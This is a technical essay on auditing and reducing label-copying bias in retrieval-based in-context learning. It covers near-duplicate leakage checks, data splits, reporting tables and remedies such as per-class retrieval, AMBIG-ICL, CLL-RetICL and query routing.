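How much label disagreement retrieval can tolerate depends on how well random demonstrations would work instead. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues reversed the labelling rule for part of the pool and compared retrieval with random, correctly labelled demonstrations. Retrieval did better until the reversed part covered about 40% of queries with 16 demonstrations, but only until about 8% with 512, because that many random examples are already informative.

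Jiang and colleagues also borrowed pools from other datasets, for example using film reviews as demonstrations for product reviews. Their label-aware selection beat two other re-ranking methods by an average of 3.2 and 4.4 points. This helps in choosing a method for a borrowed pool, but it doesn't show how much accuracy drops when the pool is borrowed. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) compared retrieval with prompts that explain their examples' answers, and found the prompts with explanations more robust on test data unlike the examples.

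In programming, demonstrations can help a lot when they closely match the test problem but hurt when they don't. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model one solved problem as a demonstration. When the new problem had a different story but the same underlying solution, the success rate rose from 29% to 63%. When the two problems shared only a type of algorithm, it fell from 24% to 17%, and when they were unrelated, it fell from 22% to 10%. These demonstrations contained whole solutions rather than just labels, so the figures don't transfer to shared labels.

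Average accuracy over all queries can hide weak performance on queries that have no similar demonstration. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) report accuracy separately for queries whose closest demonstration has low, medium or high similarity. They fine-tuned models on prompts with examples, mostly for translation. Models trained with the most similar examples did well on queries that had similar examples available, but in most settings were relatively weak on queries that did not. These models also copied more in a stress test that paired the examples with wrong answers. An auditor can use the same three similarity bands to test a model that has not been fine-tuned.

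### Near-duplicates and the RETRO test

High scores may also come from near-duplicates of the test sentences in the example pool. In the first row of the table of ratings, the smaller model scored 46.2%, 51.9%, 65.2% and 88.3% with 4, 8, 16 and 32 random examples of a person's own ratings. Accuracy rose by a nearly steady 1.4 to 1.7 points per added example, whereas the benefit of further examples normally shrinks. A steady rise would be expected if one of the 40 items in the pool revealed the answer, because 8 random draws include that item 20% of the time and 32 draws include it 80% of the time. The presence of near-duplicates is only an inference from averages, and a search for close copies would settle it.

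A near-duplicate is a pool item that differs only trivially from a query, and it usually has the same gold label. Even exact copies are common in some benchmarks. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions, 23.2% of one task's test items also appear in the training data. In another task, 80.2% of test items match a training item in both the question and the sentences needed to answer it.

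*From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) describes the typical safeguard of separating the demonstration pool from the test set before selecting any demonstrations. This keeps a test item out of its own prompt, but a pool item with nearly the same wording and the same label can still be retrieved.

The historical model for a stricter check is the evaluation of RETRO, a language model from 2021 that looked up passages in a database of 1.75 trillion tokens as it predicted text. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, first removed training documents that closely matched a test document. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of 13-token sequences found in both documents divided by the number found in either, and their limit was 0.8. They then measured the overlap that remained:

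1. Split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and find each chunk's ten nearest neighbours in the training data.
2. Find the longest run of tokens that the chunk shares with a neighbour, and divide its length s by the chunk's length m to get r = s/m.
3. Recompute the model's score using only chunks with r ≤ α, for a range of limits α.

If the benefit of retrieval disappears as α falls, it came from leaked text. On the two test sets with leakage, RETRO's advantage shrank but remained even at α = 12.5%, where chunks share fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. RETRO also beat the ordinary model on Wikipedia articles added or heavily edited after the team collected its data. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage explained only a modest fraction of the gains.

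The second check was needed because the first had missed a lot of overlapping text. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 22.96 without retrieval and 18.97 with retrieval from Wikipedia alone. With the full database it fell to 3.92, partly because the 0.8 limit had let overlapping text through.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt a small version of RETRO with about 2.5% of the data, and retrieval reduced its loss, another measure of prediction error, by 11%. Then they sorted tokens by whether each one appeared in a retrieved passage, alone or with the tokens before it. Nearly all the improvement was on tokens that did appear, and retrieval made predictions slightly worse overall on the rest. A limit of eight consecutive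 tokens therefore still allows a lot of copying.

Sorting tokens by overlap works much like the split by vote correctness and has a similar weakness. A token counts as overlapping only if a retrieved passage contains the correct next token. A model that used the passages sensibly would also benefit mostly on such tokens, so the result doesn't prove that the model was copying blindly.

For classification, a leakage filter shows only how much of the score depends on copies of the query. After an auditor removes every near-duplicate of a hotel review, seven of its eight neighbours may still be labelled "positive". Splitting the results by the neighbours' label vote shows how performance changes with the labels of these merely similar texts.

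### Choosing a split and a threshold

A random split can put near-duplicates in both the demonstration pool and the test queries, such as two messages from the same customer. Splitting by source keeps everything from one hotel, newspaper or clinic on the same side. Splitting by author does the same for each writer, or for each annotator when annotators label differently. Splitting by date takes the pool from before a cut-off and the queries from after it.

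The split should match the intended use. A hotel chain that will always have older reviews of the same hotels can leave them in the pool and split by date. To estimate accuracy on hotels it hasn't opened yet, the chain needs to split by hotel. Near-duplicates can even be legitimate in a test of the whole system, if live queries repeat old ones as often as the test queries do.

A split by source doesn't guarantee independence either. *bioLeak* (2026), which covers biomedical data, reports 21,435 near-duplicate pairs in an analysis that held out whole studies. Some probably came from the same patients' samples in different studies. The auditor should check similarity after any split.

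There is no standard similarity threshold for near-duplicates. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) uses 0.8 or more, and reports no near-duplicates among 110 test questions on four measures. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) removes items with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to a test query, and then reports that no query has a neighbour above 0.90. This confirms that the filter worked, but not that 0.90 was the right limit. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the nearest remaining neighbour had an average similarity of about 0.86, so ordinary neighbours lie just below the cut-off.

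A fixed similarity threshold can miss pairs that share an answer and remove pairs that don't. Zhang and colleagues' retold programming problems had an average similarity of 0.51 to the originals, so either limit would let them through, even though each retold problem has the same solution as its original. By contrast, the sentence about grants and its negation would count as near-duplicates under both limits. Filtering out such pairs could remove neighbours that have the wrong label, which would raise agreement. It is safer to read some of the pairs near the threshold and to report the score at several thresholds.

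Removing duplicates also shrinks the pool and can change the class mix, and either can affect accuracy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids the first problem by keeping the training set fixed and comparing test images that have a near-duplicate in it with those that don't. Adding duplicates of the training images back did not restore the original accuracy, so the drop after deduplication came from test images with copies, not from the smaller training set. However, the class mix did change, and in one run the largest class's share of a test set rose from 12.9% to 29.4%. With retrieved demonstrations, an auditor can run the system once and score queries with and without near-duplicates separately, though queries with near-duplicates may also be more typical and so easier.

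### What to report

A score with retrieved demonstrations should come with the figures that let a reader judge it as a measure of the system, of the model or of performance elsewhere. For the invented example of 1,000 queries, with some further invented details, they might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | 12,000 hotel reviews from before July, half of them positive; queries from July onwards; no pool review above 0.90 similarity to a query |
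| k and retriever | 8 nearest by cosine similarity, with the encoder named |
| Label agreement | 0.74 (chance level 0.50) |
| Vote baseline | 80.0% |
| Few-shot score | 84.0% |
| Zero-shot score | 75.6%, with the permitted labels listed in the prompt |
| Accuracy on the mismatch set | 40.0% few-shot and 66.0% zero-shot, on 200 queries |

The table gives the size of the mismatch set because scores on a set of 200 queries are uncertain by about 7 points either way. If the system will also use another demonstration pool, the table needs a second column for that pool, covering agreement, the vote baseline, the few-shot score and accuracy on the mismatch set.

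## Choosing demonstrations and prompts that reduce the bias

If an audit shows that a system relies too heavily on the labels of its retrieved demonstrations, its builder can choose different demonstrations, present them differently, change the model, or decide for each query whether to use the model at all. Contextual calibration corrects the output instead, but with retrieved demonstrations it can remove useful evidence along with the bias.

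### Equal numbers from each class

Per-class retrieval stops one label from dominating the prompt:

1. Split the pool by label.
2. Rank each part by similarity to the query.
3. Take the top K from each of the N classes and shuffle the N × K demonstrations.

Suppose a customer writes to the bicycle shop, "I ordered the wrong tyre. Can I send it back for my money?" The gold label is "refund". These are the pool messages that matter:

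| Rank | Message | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I ordered the wrong tyre. Can I swap it for a wider one? | order | 0.86 |
| 2 | Can I add a second tyre to my order? | order | 0.82 |
| 3 | The tyre you sent doesn't fit and I want my money back. | refund | 0.81 |
| 4 | Has the tyre I ordered come in yet? | order | 0.79 |
| 5 | Which tyre should I order for a touring bike? | order | 0.77 |
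| 6 | My tyre keeps going flat. Can you fix it? | repair | 0.74 |
| 7 | Please refund the helmet I sent back. | refund | 0.70 |
| 12 | Could you fit a new tyre while I wait? | repair | 0.63 |

Top-k retrieval with k = 6 takes the first six rows. Four of them are orders, so a majority vote wrongly gives "order". Per-class retrieval with K = 2 takes ranks 1 and 2 for orders, 3 and 7 for refunds, and 6 and 12 for repairs. Label agreement rises from 1/6 to 2/6, and a plain vote is tied. But orders still have the highest summed similarity (1.68, against 1.51 for refunds and 1.37 for repairs), and the nearest message is still an order. Retrieving equal numbers from each class therefore helps counter a preference for the majority label, but does little to stop a model from copying its closest match.

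Balancing the demonstrations across classes can also lower accuracy, because the label counts among retrieved neighbours are often good evidence of the right answer. Suppose a model assigns a hotel review a 60% probability of being negative from its text alone, but seven of its eight neighbours are positive, and 90% of reviews with such neighbours are positive. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and the classes are equally common, the odds are 9 × 40/60 = 6 to 1 in favour of positive. With four neighbours from each class, the count is the same for every review and carries no information, so the model may predict "negative" instead.

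Whether balancing improves overall accuracy depends on how often the vote is right. In the earlier example, the vote is right for 800 of 1,000 queries. Suppose balancing lowers accuracy on those 800 from 95% to 88% and raises it on the 200 in the mismatch set from 40% to 60%. The system then loses 56 correct answers and gains 40. With these accuracies, balancing helps only if the vote is right for less than about 74% of queries.

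Published results fit this account fairly well. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CLL-RetICL*, compared several selection methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Mistral Large. Average accuracy over the three models, in percent, was:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Plain top-k | Per-class | Cluster centres | CLL-RetICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.7 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
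| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 68.1 | 72.4 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| CARER (six emotions in tweets) | 57.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 72.9 |
| BBC News (five topics) | 91.2 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

Balancing helped on CoLA, where neighbours' labels should be weak evidence because grammaticality has little to do with a sentence's topic. It hurt on news topic classification, where those labels should be strong evidence. However, other tables in the same work put Llama's per-class score on CoLA at 64.5% instead of 74.5%, which would reduce the per-class average to 77.5%. It also isn't clear whether plain retrieval received as many demonstrations as the per-class method, which used three from each class. The averages also hide differences between models. On BBC News, balancing lowered Mistral's score by 5.8 points but raised Llama's by 1.4.

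Some of the benefit comes from showing every label at least once. *Logit Separability-Driven Samples and Multiple Class-Related Words Selection for Advancing In-Context Learning* (2024) removed one demonstration from prompts that had one per class, and the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 82.9% to 79.5%. On the TREC questions, it fell from 78.4% to 68.0%. The selection method had rated the removed demonstration highest, so its quality may account for part of the loss. Models also gave fewer usable answers in Long and colleagues' study when the demonstrations all had the same label.

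Balancing demonstrations across classes should help rare classes most. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024), a theoretical study, derives a significant drop in accuracy for a class with far fewer demonstrations than the other, and recommends balancing for problems such as fraud detection. But if the pool contains only three refund messages, balancing will give every query the same three.

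The main drawback of balancing demonstrations across classes is a longer prompt. Three demonstrations per class means 18 for the six emotions of CARER and 450 for the 150 classes of CLINC150. Balancing has failed if it loses more correct answers on queries with a correct vote than it gains on the mismatch set, or if flipping the nearest demonstration's label still changes as many predictions as before.

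### Diversity constraints

Another option is to make the demonstrations less alike. The simplest version, which Lyu and colleagues call "diverse nearest", retrieves a large number of neighbours (4,096 in their tests) and draws the k demonstrations from them at random. This keeps the demonstrations on roughly the right subject without filling the prompt with near-copies of the query. The method beat plain nearest neighbours on all the models they tried, but their demonstrations had random labels, which makes close matches unusually harmful.

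Demonstrations can be chosen for both diversity and label balance. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing software requirements, treats label balance as a constraint on whichever selection method is used. With four demonstrations and two classes, a diversity-based selector takes the two most diverse positive examples and the two most diverse negative ones.

Choosing diverse demonstrations lowers accuracy when the selection ignores the query. The method in the "cluster centres" column of the table above groups similar pool items and takes the most central item from each group. Its accuracy was 7.4 points lower than plain top-k's on CARER and 5.6 points lower on BBC News. A builder can detect this loss by separately scoring queries with close neighbours, since they lose the most accuracy when the selector passes over those neighbours.

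### AMBIG-ICL: examples from the decision boundary

With many classes, equal numbers of each would waste most of the prompt on labels that nobody would consider for the query. Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, keep only the labels between which the model is undecided:

1. Run the model zero-shot on the query and note its two most probable labels.
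2. Rank the pool by similarity to the query, as usual.
3. Keep pool items whose gold label is one of those two.
4. Of these, keep the ones that the model gets wrong zero-shot.
5. Of these, keep the ones where the model's wrong answer is also one of the two labels.
6. Put the four or eight most similar survivors in the prompt.

One of their queries, from a set of comments labelled by emotion, is "Ok! I like making friends". The model was uncertain between "love" and "joy". Plain retrieval returned four comments about friends, only one of which was labelled "love" or "joy", and the model answered "joy". With demonstrations chosen by AMBIG-ICL, it answered "love", the gold label.

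Gao and colleagues tested AMBIG-ICL with two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2 on three tasks with 4 to 28 labels. Compared with plain retrieval, the full method raised macro-F1 by an average of 3.9 points on the medium model and 1.4 on the large one. The medium model scored 46.8 with no demonstrations, 45.6 with four chosen by plain retrieval, and 49.8 with four chosen by AMBIG-ICL, so part of its gain only made up for the drop caused by plain retrieval.

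AMBIG-ICL doesn't remove the label shortcut and may strengthen it. On average, 44.2% of its demonstrations carried the query's gold label, compared with 30.9% under plain retrieval. Gao and colleagues say the method works because of this agreement, since the two most probable labels are a good proxy for the gold label. But their results suggest that agreement isn't the whole explanation. On a set of sexist comments in four categories, step 3 alone gave the large model 50.3% agreement and a macro-F1 of 62.6. Adding steps 4 and 5 cut agreement to 42.3%, about the level of plain retrieval, yet macro-F1 was 62.9. Examples that are hard for the model may therefore help it learn the boundary between categories, although differences this small could be noise.

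The method needs an extra model call for every query and zero-shot predictions for the pool. It also selects demonstrations that are less similar to the query, because it has to search through more neighbours. For the sexist comments, finding four demonstrations meant searching up to 16 neighbours with step 3 alone, 55 with step 4 and more than 250 with step 5. The method fails when the gold label is outside the model's top two, because the prompt then contains no example of the right answer. A builder can count how often this happens on labelled queries before adopting the method.

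### CLL-RetICL: examples that fit their label's name

Lin and colleagues designed CLL-RetICL to keep the balance of per-class retrieval but choose better examples within each class. They noticed that misleading demonstrations often lay close to the name of the opposite label in the embedding space. Their method embeds the label names along with the texts and scores each candidate sᵢ, with label yᵢ, as

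sim(q, sᵢ) + w · log( exp(sim(sᵢ, yᵢ)) / average of exp(sim(sᵢ, y)) over the other labels y )

with w = 1. The top K candidates from each class go into the prompt, grouped by class.

With two labels, the second term is the candidate's similarity to its own label minus its similarity to the other label. For one film review in SST-2, the nearest negative sentence has a similarity of 0.501 to the query, 0.111 to the word "Negative" and 0.187 to "Positive", so it scores 0.425. A sentence less similar to the query (0.379) ranks higher, with a score of 0.465, because its similarity is 0.173 to "Negative" and only 0.087 to "Positive".

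CLL-RetICL had the highest average on three of the four datasets in the table, but on BBC News it scored 1.4 points below plain top-k. The method still needs its term for similarity to the query, since removing it lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 53.2% on CARER and from 91.5% to 75.2% on BBC News.

Lin and colleagues say that the method prevents copying by keeping demonstrations at a safe distance from the query. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it still favors closer demonstrations, and a near-duplicate of the query with typical wording for its label would rank first in its class. They measured accuracy but did not run the label-flipping test, which is needed to check whether copying declined.

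The method needs only embeddings of the label names and no training. The names must be meaningful, so it can't use labels such as "class0". On TREC, it scored one point higher than per-class retrieval with full label names and one point lower with abbreviations such as "ENTY". Grouping by class also puts the same class last in every prompt, so an unexplained rise in predictions of that class may be a sign of recency bias. Shuffling the demonstrations is an easy way to check.

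### Adjacent sentences and synonym labels

Lyu and colleagues' Z-ICL changes the demonstrations' texts and the names of their labels. They built it for a situation with no labelled examples at all:

1. Find the sentences in a large unlabelled corpus that are nearest to the query.
2. Replace each one with the sentence next to it in its original document, which probably has a similar subject but different wording.
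3. Give each sentence a random label, written as a synonym. If the permitted answers are "great" and "terrible", the demonstrations use "good" and "bad".
4. Ask for one of the original labels.

Since the labels are random, any copying does harm, and both changes aim to prevent it. Average scores for GPT-J with 16 demonstrations, on the six datasets whose subject matter the corpus covered, were:

| Prompt | Channel scoring | Direct scoring |
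|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| Random sentences, random labels | 60.7 | 59.4 |
| Nearest sentences, random labels (naive version) | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Adjacent sentences, synonyms of random labels | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Random training examples, gold labels | 67.9 | 65.4 |

The two changes together added 7.3 points to the naive version with channel scoring, but only 1.7 with direct scoring, the ordinary method. The score on tweets with direct scoring fell from 32.3 to 20.5.

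Further tests with channel scoring suggest that the changes reduce copying. Random words worked better as labels than the original labels, and synonyms worked better still. Synonyms helped most with the nearest sentences and least with adjacent ones, as expected if both changes address the same problem. When Lyu and colleagues disabled the attention heads most responsible for copying, results also improved most for the nearest sentences and least for adjacent ones. Disabling these heads had much less effect when the labels were synonyms.

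These gains don't carry over to a pool with correct labels. A label applies to the text that someone annotated, so using the next sentence instead loses the correct label. When Lin and colleagues tried Z-ICL on their three newer models, it scored below plain top-k on all four datasets, including 61.4% on CoLA, nearly seven points below zero-shot.

A builder can reuse the synonym labels with gold-labelled demonstrations. The hotel's demonstrations could say "good" and "bad" while the instructions ask for "positive" or "negative". Copying a label word for word is then useless, but the model can still copy its meaning, and Feucht and colleagues found attention heads that do this. The builder has to choose the synonyms, and the model may give some answers in the wrong vocabulary. If swapping "good" and "bad" still changes most predictions, the model has translated the labels before following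 them.

### Training on contexts of mixed similarity

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses demonstrations. Malu and colleagues trained models on prompts with up to five examples and varied how those examples were chosen. When given a close match at test time, models trained only with random examples gained almost nothing and did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Models trained only with the nearest examples were weak on queries without close neighbours.

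Their remedy mixes random and similar examples in training. A share 1 − p of the training prompts has random examples, p/2 has the most similar ones, and p/2 has one similar example among random ones. With p = 0.4, these shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The prompts with one similar example are meant to teach the model to tell relevant examples from irrelevant ones. In a small share ε of the first two kinds of prompt, a paraphrase of the target, with the target's own answer, replaces one example.

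The mixture was among the best methods at every level of similarity for translation, database queries and semantic parsing, in tests on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Results were stable for p and ε between 0.1 and 0.5. Removing the paraphrases lowered accuracy on queries with very close matches, while removing the similar examples lowered it on queries with moderately close matches.

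Malu and colleagues report less copying on a stress test that puts a paraphrase of the query in the prompt, shuffles the answers, and measures how closely the output resembles an answer attached to some other example. Output that follows the paraphrase's answer counts as proper use of the context, even though the shuffling has made that answer wrong. The recipe may therefore stop a model from copying irrelevant examples while leaving it just as likely to follow the label of the example nearest the query. Malu and colleagues also did not test classification, so the recipe is only a promising idea for reducing label shortcuts.

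The recipe requires a fine-tuning run and a second model to write the paraphrases. Accuracy by similarity band shows whether it worked. If accuracy is flat across the bands, the model has stopped using close examples, and if it is poor only in the lowest band, the model still relies on them too much.

### Pruning copying neurons

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, change a trained model without fine-tuning it:

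1. Give the model prompts that map words to their number of vowels, and keep those where it wrongly repeats a number from the prompt.
2. Scale each neuron from zero up to its normal value in 20 steps, and estimate how much it shifts probability between the right answer and the answers in the prompt.
3. Set the neurons with the highest scores to zero. Choose the layer and the share to remove, from 1% to 10%, by accuracy on further vowel-counting prompts.

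The same neurons then stay off for every other task. The gains were largest with a single demonstration. The 350-million-parameter OPT model's accuracy at converting letters to upper case rose from 24% to 51% with one demonstration and from 92% to 97% with four. Removing random neurons instead left it at 23% and 92%. A few results got slightly worse. For example, OPT's accuracy at finding the smallest number in a list fell from 44% to 41% with four demonstrations. Ali and colleagues also report improvements for Llama 2 and Llama 3 on SST-2 and SST-5.

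They count an answer as "copied" if it is wrong and appears among the demonstrations' answers. In sentiment classification with both labels in the prompt, this includes every wrong label, however the model arrived at it, and excludes correct labels copied from a neighbour. A drop in copying errors is therefore not evidence that a classifier has stopped following its neighbours. Less copying can also make classification worse, as it did in Şahin and colleagues' model.

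Pruning requires access to the model's weights and changes the model for everyone who uses it. It has failed for this purpose if unusable answers increase or the label-following rate stays the same.

### Choosing a route for each query

The methods so far treat all queries alike, although neighbours' labels are reliable for some and misleading for others. A router can use that difference:

1. If the nearest neighbour's similarity is below a limit, ask the model zero-shot.
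2. Otherwise, if the modal label's share M(q) is high enough, return the vote.
3. Otherwise, give the model the demonstrations.

Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent:

| Neighbours | Share of queries | Vote | Model with demonstrations | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and in agreement | 60% | 95 | 93 | 80 |
| Similar but in conflict | 30% | 60 | 72 | 69 |
| None similar | 10% | 50 | 55 | 70 |

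Choosing the best method in each row gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 72 + 0.1 × 70 = 85.6%, compared with 82.9% for always giving the model the demonstrations, and uses the model for only 40% of queries.

The earlier comparisons on political texts and tables are good evidence for using the vote when neighbours agree, and fair evidence for using the model when they conflict. The cut-off for M(q) has to be set on held-out data of the same kind, because Wang and colleagues found that the vote beat the model on tables even when the majority was small. The evidence for the zero-shot rule is weaker. The clearest case is from programming, where including an unrelated solved problem cut a model's success rate by more than half.

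Routing makes the system's reliance on neighbours' labels explicit but doesn't reduce it. When the neighbours unanimously vote for a wrong label, the system returns that label without checking it against the model. One safeguard that takes little compute is to also send a random 5% of the queries with unanimous votes to the model zero-shot. If the vote and the model disagree increasingly often, the pool no longer matches the queries.

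In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present DiSP, a trained alternative that judges whether a particular set of demonstrations will help. They first run the language model on each training query with many random prompts, each containing one example per class, and record how often it succeeds. They then train a small router to predict a query's difficulty from its text, on four levels, and train judges to predict whether a given prompt will succeed on a given query. For a new query, the system draws random prompts until a judge accepts one or the budget runs out. If a fifth of random prompts would work, ten draws have an 89% chance of including at least one that works (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For queries that the router rates hardest, the system skips the judging, uses one random prompt and attaches a warning. It also attaches a warning when no prompt is accepted.

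Over five datasets, average accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Zero-shot | Random, one per class | BM25 retrieval | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.8 | 77.8 | 80.5 | 82.9 |

Preparation took under seven minutes of GPU time per dataset on average, compared with 157 minutes for the slowest alternative, but the builder has to repeat the preparation after changing the model, the pool or the prompt format.

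With one demonstration per class, DiSP can't gain accuracy from most demonstrations sharing the test answer. Its judge could still act as a hidden classifier, identifying the query's class and favouring prompts that push the model towards it, for instance by placing that class's label last. Comparing the last label in accepted prompts with the gold label would show whether this happens.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also report results relevant to simpler routers. They found that queries that were easy with demonstrations were not always easy without them. On the queries the router rated easiest, Llama's accuracy on SST-2 was 95.0% without demonstrations and 95.7% with them, but on TREC it was 76.9% without them and 90.4% with them. Of the queries that DiSP flagged with a warning, 88.3% were at the hardest level. But it flagged only 2.2% of all queries, while about 17% were at that level when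 averaged over datasets and models, so it missed most of them.

### Matching the remedy to the audit

The table below gives a starting point for each audit result. After any change, the builder should repeat the label flips and rescore the mismatch set, both on queries not used to choose the remedy.

| Audit result | Try first | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote is usually right, and live queries resemble the test | Keep top-k retrieval, and return the vote when neighbours agree | Occasional zero-shot checks | Zero-shot answers disagree with the vote more and more often |
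| Predictions follow the majority label, and the vote is often wrong | Per-class retrieval in random order | Longer prompts | More answers lost where the vote is right than gained where it is wrong |
| Predictions follow the nearest label even with equal numbers | Draw from a wider set of neighbours, with synonym labels | Less relevant examples | Flipping the nearest label changes as many predictions as before |
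| There are many labels, and most errors are between the model's top two | AMBIG-ICL | Zero-shot runs on queries and pool | The gold label is often outside the top two |
| No labelled pool exists | Adjacent sentences with synonym labels | A large text corpus | Accuracy is below zero-shot |
| Demonstrations hurt when none is close to the query | Zero-shot below a similarity limit | Labelled queries to set the limit | Zero-shot is no better on held-out queries below the limit |
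| Prompt changes don't help, and the builder can fine-tune | Training on contexts of mixed similarity | A training run and paraphrases | Accuracy is flat across similarity bands, or poor in the lowest |
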